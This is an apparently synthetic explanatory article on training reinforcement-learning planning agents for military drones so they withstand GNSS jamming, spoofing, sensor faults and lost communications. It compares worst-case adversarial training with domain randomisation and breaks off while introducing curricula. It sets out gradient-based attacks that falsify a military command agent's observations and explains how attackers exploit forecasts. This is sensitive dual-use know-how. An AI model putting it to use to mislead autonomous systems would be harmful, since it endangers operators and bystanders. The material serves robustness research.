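# Training planning agents for military autonomy under interference, sensor failure and lost communications

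## What a planning agent is and how contested conditions break it

A planning agent is software that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Aboard an uncrewed aircraft or boat, or on a computer that directs several of them, it mostly chooses routes, assigns tasks to vehicles, and revises these plans when circumstances change. DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, explains that developers train agents in simulation and then transfer them to physical machines because real-world training is expensive. Armed forces want to use planning agents in what they call contested environments. The research institute GovAI, in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, uses the term for places where access to the internet and remote computing is absent, degraded, intermittent or limited. An opponent may also jam satellite navigation (GNSS, which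 includes GPS) or feed false data to sensors. An agent that does well in an undisturbed simulation can do very badly in these conditions, and researchers disagree about the remedy.

### What the agent decides

Planning is one of several jobs on an autonomous aircraft. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), from AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, divides these jobs into layers. Sensing and perception software turns raw signals into an estimate of where the aircraft is and what surrounds it. Mission-level software selects goals and orders activities, a guidance layer turns those into paths, and feedback control moves the aircraft along them. AIAA acknowledges that these layers have no universally accepted definition, but they are good enough here to define a planning agent as software that does the mission and guidance work.

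The example from here on is an unarmed aircraft that surveys a coastline. Perception software produces an estimate such as "over the river mouth, battery at half". The planning agent decides to photograph the northern strip next and return by an inland route. Flight control keeps the wings level on the way. If the position estimate is wrong, the planner may choose a bad route even though its own code has no fault, and a working flight controller will then hold the aircraft steadily on that route.

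When there are several aircraft, the agent also divides the work among them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-level design for a group of communications drones. At set intervals, a high-level controller assigns each drone to a service zone, to charging, to exploration or to avoiding interference. A low-level controller chooses movement and altitude at every step. The US Air Force makes a similar separation in its purchasing. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, now in semi-autonomous flight tests, develops mission software independently of the airframe. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) quotes a programme official calling this approach "mission autonomy sold separately".

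### How the agent learns to decide

Such a task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. For drones, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Delivery Drone-Based Participatory Sensing in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the states usually encode position, energy and outstanding tasks, while the actions determine routes and which tasks to serve.

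A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action; in current work it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over one run of the task. Researchers often discount later rewards and write

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes a safe landing an hour from now count almost as much as a good photograph taken now. Reinforcement learning is a search for a policy with a high expected return by trial and error. The agent flies the simulated task over and over, and after each batch of runs the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high returns become more likely.

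The survey aircraft has access only to sensor readings, never to the true state. The partially observable Markov decision process extends the model to this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an agent that maintains a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it from its previous belief, its last action and the new observation. In a team, each aircraft has its own observations and its own belief, though all share one reward. Most failures in contested conditions occur in the steps that link the true state to the agent's belief.

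### Interference, failing sensors and lost messages

In active interference, an opponent may jam a radio signal to block it, or spoof it by substituting a false one, which makes a GNSS receiver report the wrong position. An opponent with access to the data may also alter observations directly. To study these attacks, researchers need a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the agent. A common threat model lets the attacker add a disturbance δ to the observation o, so that the agent receives o + δ, and caps the size of δ at a perturbation budget ε. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) also limits how often the adversary acts, by having it corrupt the observed state with a set probability. Wu and colleagues list the environment, rewards,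 actions and the policy itself as targets in addition to observations.

Sensing can degrade without an opponent. Noise makes the aircraft's belief about its position less precise, and an outage deprives the belief of new evidence, so its errors grow as the flight continues. A false position is worse than either, because the belief can become precise and wrong. Friendly jamming can cause an outage. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical evacuation aircraft crashed at night into mountains in New Mexico after a nearby military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS. By contrast, RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) attributes the GPS interference that affected Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026 to a probable Russian naval source.

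Delayed or lost communications disrupt coordination. An aircraft that has not heard from its partner for ten minutes must guess which strips the partner has already photographed, so both may cover the same strip and miss another. Even an aircraft flying alone loses contact with the operator who could have approved a change of plan, and access to any computing it was using over the link. GovAI argues that large AI models will probably not fit on small drones in the near term and so depend on links that an enemy can jam.

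These categories overlap. Interference is a cause, while a dead receiver or a missing message is a symptom that bad weather or a broken cable can also produce. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, who attacked a simulated command agent in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), note that battlefield data may contain noise from the way sensors collect it as well as from enemy tampering. Sensing and communication can also fail together. In the air traffic scheme that Zongo and colleagues study, each aircraft broadcasts its own GPS-derived position, so corrupted broadcasts make the whole traffic picture unreliable for everyone who uses it.

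In a planner, small errors also add up. A photo classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next, but a survey aircraft that turns too early because of a false position must then plan from the wrong place with less battery. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a recurring theme of the field. It also describes training as difficult because overly strong attacks leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak ones teach it little. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 20 simulated control tasks to test agents that plan with a learned internal model of their surroundings. Corrupted images affected the agents' stored beliefs and predictions as well as their next action, and early or frequent corruption was especially harmful.

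### Why an opponent differs from a fault

Security engineers say that reliable software has to work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while secure software has to work on Satan's computer. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes the latter as giving "answers which are subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". A receiver that fails at random in one flight out of a thousand will mostly fail where it matters little, but an opponent who can cause one failure in a thousand flights will choose the flight and the minute when it does the most harm.

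Attackers also differ from storms and worn bearings in that they can respond to forecasts, so the probability of an attack can depend on the defence. This difference is harder to design around. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who can anticipate the ranking avoids the top two, where the defender is ready, and the bottom two, which seem too unlikely to work, and picks the middle one. Acting on a reasonable forecast can therefore make it wrong.

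Secrecy does not remove the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack B has a 60% chance of success and attack A 30%, so a defender who expects the attacker to choose the better odds guards only against B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not, guarding only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the same budget between A and B saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the action with the best worst-case expected result across that list. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches a compatible result for the defence of several sites. It finds that the defender does better against chance by concentrating resources where they have the highest impact, and against a strategic opponent by spreading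 them to protect the most vulnerable site.

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) criticise recent work on drone navigation for dealing mostly with noisy actions or harmless changes in conditions, when real adversaries actively distort sensor readings. Modelling the adversary is not an easy solution, because DSIAC notes that doing so precisely is often impossible.

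### Measuring robustness

Robustness is how much of its nominal performance an agent keeps under interference or failure, where nominal performance is how well it performs with nothing attacked or broken. Researchers measure robustness in different ways, which can give conflicting results.

Average return is the mean return over many runs in which disturbances occur as often as the tester expects. It suits random faults with a known rate, but a rare disaster may barely change it.

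Worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any attack within the threat model can force on the agent. Testers can't try every attack, so they estimate it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains three types of attacker separately against each agent, runs each attack for 1,000 episodes, and takes the lowest result. A fourth type might do more damage, so this estimate is better read as an upper bound on the true worst-case return.

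Some researchers also look at the worst runs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the lowest return and the mean return of the worst 1% and 5% of runs. On a simulated hopping robot, the training method SA-Reg has a higher minimum than a rival method, Radial (992 against 955), but Radial has the higher mean over the worst 5% of runs (1,016 against 999). A ranking can therefore depend on the measure, though these gaps are smaller than the reported spread of the minimum and do not settle which method is better.

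Dividing an agent's return under attack by its return without attack allows comparison across tasks with different reward scales, but it flatters weak agents. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) average the return over attacks of increasing strength and divide by the undisturbed return. In a simulated moon landing, an agent trained with the DQN algorithm kept 0.79 of its return under a simple attack. An agent trained with another algorithm, PPO, scored between 1.28 and 1.47, so it appeared to improve under every attack. Mohan and colleagues reject that reading because the PPO agent was poor to begin with (its best training reward was 122.5, against 273.4 for DQN) and small disturbances sometimes made it perform better. On their driving task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence, as would a policy that ignored its observations.

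### A choice between two routes

The survey aircraft can reach its site by a short route over open water, where it relies almost entirely on GNSS to navigate, or by a long route along the shore, where a camera can match landmarks. The short route has a return of 100 with GNSS and 20 without. The long route uses more battery and has a return of 80 with GNSS and 70 without.

| | With GNSS | Without GNSS | Ratio | Average, p = 0.1 | Average, p = 0.5 |
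|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 92 | 60 |
| Long route | 80 | 70 | 0.88 | 79 | 75 |

An agent that trains without jamming learns the short route, which returns 100 while the long route returns 80. An agent trained for the worst case learns the long route, because under jamming it returns 70 and the short route returns 20. If the agent is trained to maximize average return, the route it learns depends on p, the probability of jamming. The short route has an average return of 100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p, and the long route has 80(1 − p) + 70p = 80 − 10p. These are equal when 20 = 70p, so p = 2/7, or about 29%. The short route is better on average below this probability, and the long route is better above it.

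So a developer who trains across random conditions has to choose p, and a wrong choice lowers the agent's average score. Training at p = 0.5 for a region where the true rate is 0.1 produces an agent that flies the long route and loses 13 points a flight on average. The opposite mistake loses 15. Public figures are of limited help in choosing p. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites 36,253 interference events recorded by the UN's civil aviation agency between January 2023 and September 2024, but that count doesn't give the probability for one flight over one bay.

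The estimate of p is misleading as well as uncertain when an opponent decides whether to jam based on the aircraft's route. Suppose the aircraft has flown the long route all year. Jamming it would lower the survey's score by only 10 points a flight, so the opponent has not done so, and the estimate of p from the flight records is near zero. An agent retrained on those records takes the short route, where jamming lowers the score by 80 points, which gives the opponent a reason to start jamming.

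The aircraft could do better than either fixed route if it could reliably test the GNSS signal before committing itself. It would take the short route on clear days and the long one on jammed days, for an average of 100 − 30p, which is 97 at p = 0.1 and 85 at p = 0.5. The gain depends on the test being right, because a spoofed signal that passes it sends the aircraft over open water with a false position.

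### Where robustness might come from

The competing views in the field differ in how they handle p. Supporters of worst-case training train the agent against a computed attacker that does the most harm its budget allows, and they accept somewhat worse performance in undisturbed conditions. Those who favour domain randomisation vary jamming, noise, weather and sensor faults at random across simulations, hoping that this broad experience will carry over to conditions nobody listed. Others train the agent against an opponent that learns alongside it, so that the rate and timing of jamming respond to the routes the aircraft takes.

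A fourth group seeks robustness by adding runtime safeguards outside the trained policy that check its inputs or override its actions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) presents these safeguards as a complement to robust training or a substitute for it. It can be hard to tell which part of a system makes it robust. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) examined the parts of a defence that applies worst-case reasoning both while the agent learns and when it picks an action. On three small simulated tasks, most of the robustness came from the rule for picking actions and little from the training, but the rule could be overly cautious when no attacker was present.

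## The case for training against a worst-case attacker

In 2024 Dabholkar and colleagues at Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory trained a neural network to command one side in the strategy game StarCraft II and then tampered with what it observed. At each step the network received a 256 × 256 image of the map and 287 numbers describing the units and the state of the game. For each group of units, it either did nothing or sent the group to one of nine areas of the map, and the game engine handled the movement.

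The agents played two scenarios. In TigerClaw, which Army experts designed, the agent's side attacks across a dry riverbed. In NTC, set on terrain around Fort Irwin, it defends. The researchers trained agents for both scenarios with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (about 134,000 simulated battles) and A3C (about 376,000). Observations were accurate throughout training and the opposing side followed a fixed script, so the agents never faced an adversary that adapted to them.

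The attack changes the observation x in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L measures how far the network's output has moved from the action it originally preferred. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each number in the observation increases L, and the attack shifts every number in its direction by the same small amount ε. Computing the gradient requires full access to the network, which a real enemy might not have.

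Across 100 battles per setting, the median reward fell steeply in most cases at perturbation budgets of only 0.05 and 0.08, and larger budgets added less and less damage. Dabholkar and colleagues judged 0.1 the best compromise between harm and concealment. Under attack, units often moved back and forth around one spot or headed for parts of the map where they had no task. The attack was unreliable at small budgets, with rewards varying widely between battles. The researchers chose this attack because it needed little computation, and a stronger one with the same budget would probably do more harm. They tested no defence. They also reported no comparison with random noise of the same size, so their results don't separate the effect of the attacker's choices from that of noise in general.

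One of the four agents, the A3C agent in TigerClaw, kept most of its reward even at budgets above 0.1, but it had earned much less than the PPO agent before any attack. To test whether the algorithm was responsible, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps, instead of about 40 million, until its reward was similarly low, and it proved just as resistant. They then sampled 10,000 random points within the budget around one observation, and found that both weak agents nearly always produced the same output as before. They call this flatness, and leave its relation to training quality for later work. A plausible explanation is that a good commander has to respond to small differences on the map, and an attacker can imitate those differences. An agent that sends its units to the same place whatever the map shows can't be misled in this way, but it also commands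 poorly.

### Why random disturbances may miss the weak points

Supporters of worst-case training point to the size of the input. The StarCraft image has 65,536 pixels, and random noise pushes some in harmful directions and others in harmless ones, so most of the effect cancels out. An attacker can push every pixel in its harmful direction. If a network's output were a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of equal size w, random pushes of size ε would typically change it by ε√n·w, while chosen pushes would change it by εn·w. With 65,536 pixels, the chosen pushes would have 256 times the effect. Real networks aren't weighted sums, so the figure is only illustrative, but the same effect can let an agent pass millions of random trials and still fail against a small deliberate change.

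*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares disturbances chosen by an attacker with random ones. Its agents cook and serve soup in the game Overcooked, and the attacker may place up to three objects, such as an onion on a counter, before play begins. On the layout called Cross, agents trained by self-play scored an average of 399.5 in the usual kitchen, 36.1 after random placements and 5.0 after chosen ones. Chosen placements lowered scores more than random ones on all six layouts. But random placements still lowered these agents' scores by at least 74% on every layout, so this evidence also supports training across varied conditions.

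Training against the worst case also spares the developer from estimating how often attacks happen, because no attacker in the threat model can push a policy's return below its worst-case return. This matters when the opponent controls the frequency of attacks, as with the two survey routes. The developer must still specify the threat model, and the main methods differ in what they include in it.

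### Planning for the worst dynamics

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single rule for what happens next with a set of possible rules. For each state s and action a, the developer specifies a set U(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s, a), of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. The agent picks the action whose worst outcome is best. To solve the equation, a computer starts with a guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each pass shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.98 about 114 passes reduce it tenfold.

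The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics lie inside the set. The calculation also assumes rectangularity, which lets nature or the enemy choose the worst distribution separately for every state and action. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) calls this assumption simplifying but conservative, because it ignores correlations.

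Suppose the survey aircraft flies out along the coast and back, and each leg takes 50 minutes in still air. In a steady wind along the coast, the upwind leg takes 60 minutes and the downwind leg 43, so the round trip takes 103 minutes whichever leg comes first. Under rectangularity the wind may oppose the aircraft on both legs, so the planner allows 120 minutes. If the battery lasts 110 minutes, the planner cancels a survey that the aircraft could have completed. The assumption is a better fit for an opponent who can choose a new disturbance at every step than for the weather.

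The model is also limited because it assumes the agent always knows its true state. The worst case applies only to the outcomes of the agent's actions, not to its sensors.

### Training against a learned disturber

Exact calculation requires a manageable list of states. For larger problems, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the minimisation with a second neural network that learns to cause trouble. Their objective is

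max over μ, min over ν, of E[Σ r(s, a¹, a²)]

where the agent's policy μ chooses the action a¹ and the disturber's policy ν chooses the disturbance a². At each step the agent receives the reward r and the disturber receives −r.

The training algorithm first holds the disturber fixed and improves the agent over many simulation runs. Then it holds the agent fixed and improves the disturber, and it repeats this cycle until both policies settle. Pinto and colleagues chose a learning disturber because an agent can overfit to a fixed one, meaning that it learns to handle only one particular set of pushes. In theory, the game has an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. Computing this equilibrium exactly takes too much computation, so the alternating training only approximates it.

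The disturber in their experiments pushes on chosen points of a simulated body, such as the feet of a walking robot. They reason that many simulator errors act like unexpected forces. For example, if a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a push against the direction of motion. They trained 50 policies from different random starts on each of five tasks. Worst-case training didn't reduce average return when nothing disturbed the agents. Agents trained with a disturber earned a higher average return on four of the tasks and a similar one on the easiest, balancing a pendulum.

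*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternation to small uncrewed aircraft, on the grounds that training against random disturbances often takes a lot of data to produce robustness. It covers flight control, the layer beneath the planner, where forces are a natural model for gusts or an aircraft heavier than expected. They are a poor model for spoofing, which misleads the planner without exerting any force on the aircraft.

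### Training against false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put the attacker between the world and the agent. The true state s stays as it was, but the agent receives ν(s), a false state that the attacker picks from a permitted set B(s). The objective is

max over π, min over ν with ν(s) in B(s), of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

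where the agent draws its action from π( · | ν(s)) while the world responds according to s. For the survey aircraft, B(s) might contain every position within half a kilometre of the true one. The limit is essential, since an attacker who could report any position at all would leave the agent with no information.

In this model, the attacker's choice depends only on the current true state, and its rule for choosing never changes. The policy has no memory, so it can't detect that its reported position has just jumped, though an input filter outside the policy might. Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the same kind of repeated calculation as before can compute the damage the worst attacker would do to a fixed policy.

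Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process some deterministic policy is always optimal, but when an attacker can change what the agent observes, a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one. In a three-state example, an attacker who swaps the observations makes the normally optimal policy take the wrong action in every state and get no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. Sometimes no policy is best in every state, because improving the result in one state worsens it in another.

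Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking the agent during training and letting it learn from the results often made training unstable or added little robustness against strong attacks. They cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, that raised the score under attack from −21 to −5. Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, the algorithm searches B(s) for the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, and the penalty grows with that change.

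A theorem motivates the penalty. If D is the largest change in action probabilities that any permitted false observation can cause, the attacker can lower the return by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · r_max · D

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. In practice this promises little. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is about 19,800 times r_max, while two returns can never differ by more than 200 times r_max, so the bound says something new only when D is below about 1%. The experimental case is stronger. On ten tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, the penalty significantly improved returns under several strong attacks, and on a number of them it also improved returns without any attack.

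The penalty gives the agent some of the flatness that Dabholkar and colleagues found in their half-trained commanders. The agent is still learning to earn reward, so it has a reason to stay sensitive to differences larger than the attacker can fake. When a small difference in position calls for a different action, the penalty conflicts with the reward and makes the agent perform worse.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) combines this threat model with alternating training, in which a second network learns which false observations do the most harm and the agent trains against it. While the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This takes extra simulation and computing.

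*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) handles disturbances to the agent's actions without a second learner. It trains a network to estimate the return from each state and action, assuming that the worst disturbance of size ε or less will strike at every later step. A few steps of gradient search approximate that disturbance. The agent then maximises a weighted mix of this pessimistic estimate and an ordinary one, and the weight sets the balance between robustness and nominal performance. When the two estimates pull the policy in opposite directions, the algorithm removes from each adjustment the part that works against the other.

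### Why a full-strength attacker can spoil training

If the attacker is so strong that every run fails, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017 that very large forces made learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong attacker could always prevent the agent from completing the task.

Wang and Liu found the same problem in their kitchens, where a chosen arrangement of onions could reduce an agent's score almost to zero. They first use supervised learning to teach the agent to act in a disturbed kitchen roughly as it did in the normal one, which is seldom ideal but earns some reward. They then train it with reinforcement learning. On the Cross layout, self-play agents trained this way scored 196.3 under attack, compared with 5.0 for agents given extra ordinary training. They also scored 459.7 without an attack, up from 399.5. The training set mixed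 five chosen arrangements with five random ones, so the gains can't be attributed to worst-case examples alone.

According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the disturber in alternating training can learn faster than the agent and become overly aggressive before the agent has learned to cope. The paper proposes scoring the disturber by the harm it causes divided by the squared size of its disturbances, so a disturbance twice as large must cause four times the harm to earn the same score.

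Even when training succeeds, the resulting agent can be overly cautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this on a small grid with one rewarding goal and several cells that end the run with a penalty. Ordinary planning finds the way to the goal. Worst-case planning with a large set of possible dynamics avoids the path, because an attacker who could redirect any move near a penalty cell would make the trip not worth the risk. The calculation is correct under its assumptions. For the same reason, the survey aircraft would stay on the ground if its developers allowed for jamming everywhere at all times.

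Timidity is also visible in measured performance. Wang and Liu tested Radial, a robust training method designed for small changes to observations. In undisturbed kitchens, its agents scored 20% to 45% below the self-play agents with extra training, depending on the layout. Radial was not designed to resist the kind of attack used in these kitchens, but its lower scores in normal conditions don't depend on that.

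### Limiting the attacker so that the task stays solvable

A developer can weaken the attacker by lowering its budget everywhere, but then the agent learns little in places where it could cope with stronger attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent that loses nearly all its sensor information on open ground can recover later, but the same loss on the bridge is fatal. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it, and strong attacks near the bridge will teach it to do so. If the bridge is the only route, strong attacks there make the task impossible and the agent learns nothing.

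The 2026 method therefore sets the attacker's strength separately for each situation. Let Q_clear be the best return achievable from a given state and action with no attack, and Q_worst the best achievable against the strongest attacker. An attack is permissible if an agent that has adapted to it could still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clear − Q_worst)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 within reach. At α = 0 the attacker has its full strength, and at α = 1 it can do no harm.

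Nobody can compute these best returns exactly for a large problem, so the method approximates them. It uses a slightly outdated copy of the agent in place of the ideal one, and trains a network to predict that copy's return from each state at each attack strength. During training, the algorithm tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that still allows the required return. It then draws the attack strength at random so that about 99% of draws fall below that limit. The occasional stronger attack keeps the predictions accurate across the whole range.

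The test task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers gave an agent 20 million steps of ordinary training, then 30 million more under attack. They did three training runs per setting and measured the agent's return over 20 runs at each attack strength. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at about that strength and poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained at strengths drawn at random from the whole range were more broadly robust, but they scored below the α = 0.6 agent both under attack and in normal conditions. In supplementary tests with other attacks, specialised agents sometimes slightly outperformed the α = 0.6 agent at particular strengths.

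This is good evidence that a fixed budget is a poor training tool, but three training runs on one running robot are a small basis for a general claim. The experiments covered only attacks on observations, and nobody has yet tried the method on a planner. The developer must also choose α. If the attacker does all the harm that α permits, the agent in effect ranks its options by α times the clear return plus (1 − α) times the worst-case return. This is the average return when the probability of attack is 1 − α. For the two survey routes, the preferred route changes at 1 − α = 2/7, the break-even probability of jamming. Choosing α therefore amounts to assuming a probability of attack, which worst-case training was supposed to make unnecessary.

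### Letting evidence narrow the worst case

An agent can reduce its pessimism as it learns about its surroundings, instead of keeping it at a level fixed in advance. Choi and Li, at the University of Michigan, designed such a planner for a simulated surveillance aircraft that moves between locations and chooses how to observe each one. Every location holds one of three types of threat. The type determines how informative each way of observing is and how likely the aircraft is to be detected, which they call exposure. The planner is given the three types but not which one each location holds.

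At first the planner treats all three as possible and solves

V(s) = max over a, min over θ in U, of { r(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a; θ) V(s′) }

where θ is the type of threat and U is the set of types still plausible at that location. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each type. The planner drops types whose probability falls below a threshold and commits to one type when its probability is high enough. As U shrinks, the minimum covers fewer cases. When a single type remains everywhere, the calculation becomes ordinary planning.

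Choi and Li compared this adaptive planner with a nominal planner, which always acts on its current best guess about each threat, and a static robust planner, which prepares for the worst of the three types for the whole mission. The averages below come from 100 simulated missions of 2,000 steps over 12 locations.

| Planner | Reward from observing | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
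| Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Static robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

Total reward can exceed the reward from observing because it includes a bonus for visiting neglected places, along with penalties for exposure. The static planner always used the observation method that is safest for an aircraft that knows nothing about the threat, yet it had more than twice as many exposures as the adaptive planner. Once the adaptive planner had identified a threat, it could pick a method that was both safer and more informative against that type. The static planner's constant caution meant it gathered less information, which made it less safe.

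The ranking of the other two planners depends on how heavily the designers penalise exposure. In a second experiment, with less regular threat models and several altered settings, the designers cut the immediate penalty from 50 to 10. The nominal planner then averaged −154 and the static one −1,998, reversing their order, while the adaptive planner still led with 4,417. In a third experiment, on networks of 9 to 40 locations, the adaptive planner had the highest average total on every type of network. It also took less computing time than the static planner in the first experiment, about 32 milliseconds per step compared with 47, because it had fewer cases to check as the mission went on.

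This planner recalculates its policy during the mission instead of training a neural network. That is feasible because the problem is small and prior intelligence is assumed to supply an accurate model of every type of threat. Learning also takes time. In the third experiment, the slowest case needed about 5,200 steps to identify every threat, far more decisions than many real flights would allow.

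A more serious problem is that the simulated threats never change or respond. The planner's worst-case value is a valid lower bound only while the true type remains in the set, and the planner can remove types from the set but never restore them. Choi and Li acknowledge that the resulting policy can be biased if the set shrinks to the wrong type. An opponent who understood this rule could behave like a harmless type until the planner had ruled out the dangerous one.

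## The case for training across varied conditions and failing sensors

Choi and Li's planner starts each mission with an accurate model of every type of threat it could meet. People who favour training across varied conditions doubt that designers often have such complete models. In their view, most failures come from things the designers left out, like salt on a camera lens or an ageing battery. Training against an optimised attacker helps little with these because the attacker searches only within its threat model, so an agent trained against the worst possible shift in its GNSS position, for example, learns nothing about fog.

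DSIAC makes a similar point about military systems, which face far more unknown variables than warehouse robots do. Its example is a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast and receives very different observations. If training can't cover every condition, an agent that has learned to cope with thousands of different environments may do better in a new one than an agent that has learned to cope with only one very bad environment.

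### Averaging over many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation gives every simulation run its own settings. For the survey aircraft, the settings ξ might include the wind, the battery's capacity, the size of GNSS errors and the minute at which jamming starts, if it starts at all. The simulator draws ξ from a probability distribution P that the developer has chosen, and the training objective is

max over π of E over ξ from P of { E[G | π, ξ] }

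G is the return, so the inner expectation is the policy's average return in one world, and the outer expectation averages over worlds. The agent doesn't receive ξ, so it must either act in one way that does well across the whole range of worlds or work out from its observations which world it is in.

The choice between the two survey routes was a simple example of this, with jamming as the only setting and p as its probability. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) presents P as a way to use what the developer already knows. For instance, a developer who finds friction hard to measure can train across a wide range of friction values. Most commonly, the simulator draws each value uniformly between two limits.

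### Choosing how much to vary

At first, developers set those limits by hand. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, showed that the choice greatly affected the real-world performance of trained policies. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the process "inherently brittle" because narrow limits give too little variety and wide ones reduce performance.

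In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on small racing drones. They estimated each drone's physical parameters from flight data, then multiplied every parameter by a random factor during training. They trained separate policies with variations of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and flew each one three times. On the smaller drone, the policy trained without variation earned an average reward of about 81 in simulation but 8 in flight. The policies trained with 10%, 20% and 30% variation earned about 60, 56 and 54 in flight. Average speed fell from about 7.1 metres per second at 10% to 6.4 at 30%. The policies ranked in the same order on a larger drone. Three flights per policy is a small sample, but repeat flights gave very similar rewards except at 0%.

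This protection did not extend beyond the range of parameters used in training. Even with 30% variation, policies trained for one drone crashed in almost every simulated run on the other, whose parameters lay outside that range. A policy trained across both drones could fly both, but earned about 10 points less reward than the best specialised policy for each.

Training across wide ranges of conditions makes agents cautious because they often can't tell which conditions they face. Suppose the survey aircraft's simulated battery lasts between 60 and 140 minutes, and nothing on board measures the charge. If running out of power over water is penalized heavily enough, the policy with the highest average reward turns for home on every flight as if the battery lasted 60 minutes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of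 settings can teach an agent to ignore things that matter. For example, a simulator that pairs a healthy battery voltage with an almost empty battery would teach an aircraft to disregard its voltmeter.

The textbook's advice is to measure the important properties of the vehicle first and vary only what remains uncertain. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) automates part of this choice. Its algorithm maximises the entropy of P, the distribution of training settings, while requiring the agent to succeed in a set share of runs. Entropy measures spread and is highest when every permitted setting is equally likely. The range of settings therefore widens only as fast as the agent can cope. The developer still has to define success and choose the required share. A lower share allows more variety, which sometimes produces an agent that generalises better.

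### Raising the difficulty in steps

Training across a wide range of conditions can cause the same trouble as training against a full-strength attacker, because an untrained agent fails in most of them. A curriculum starts with easy conditions and makes them harder as the agent improves.

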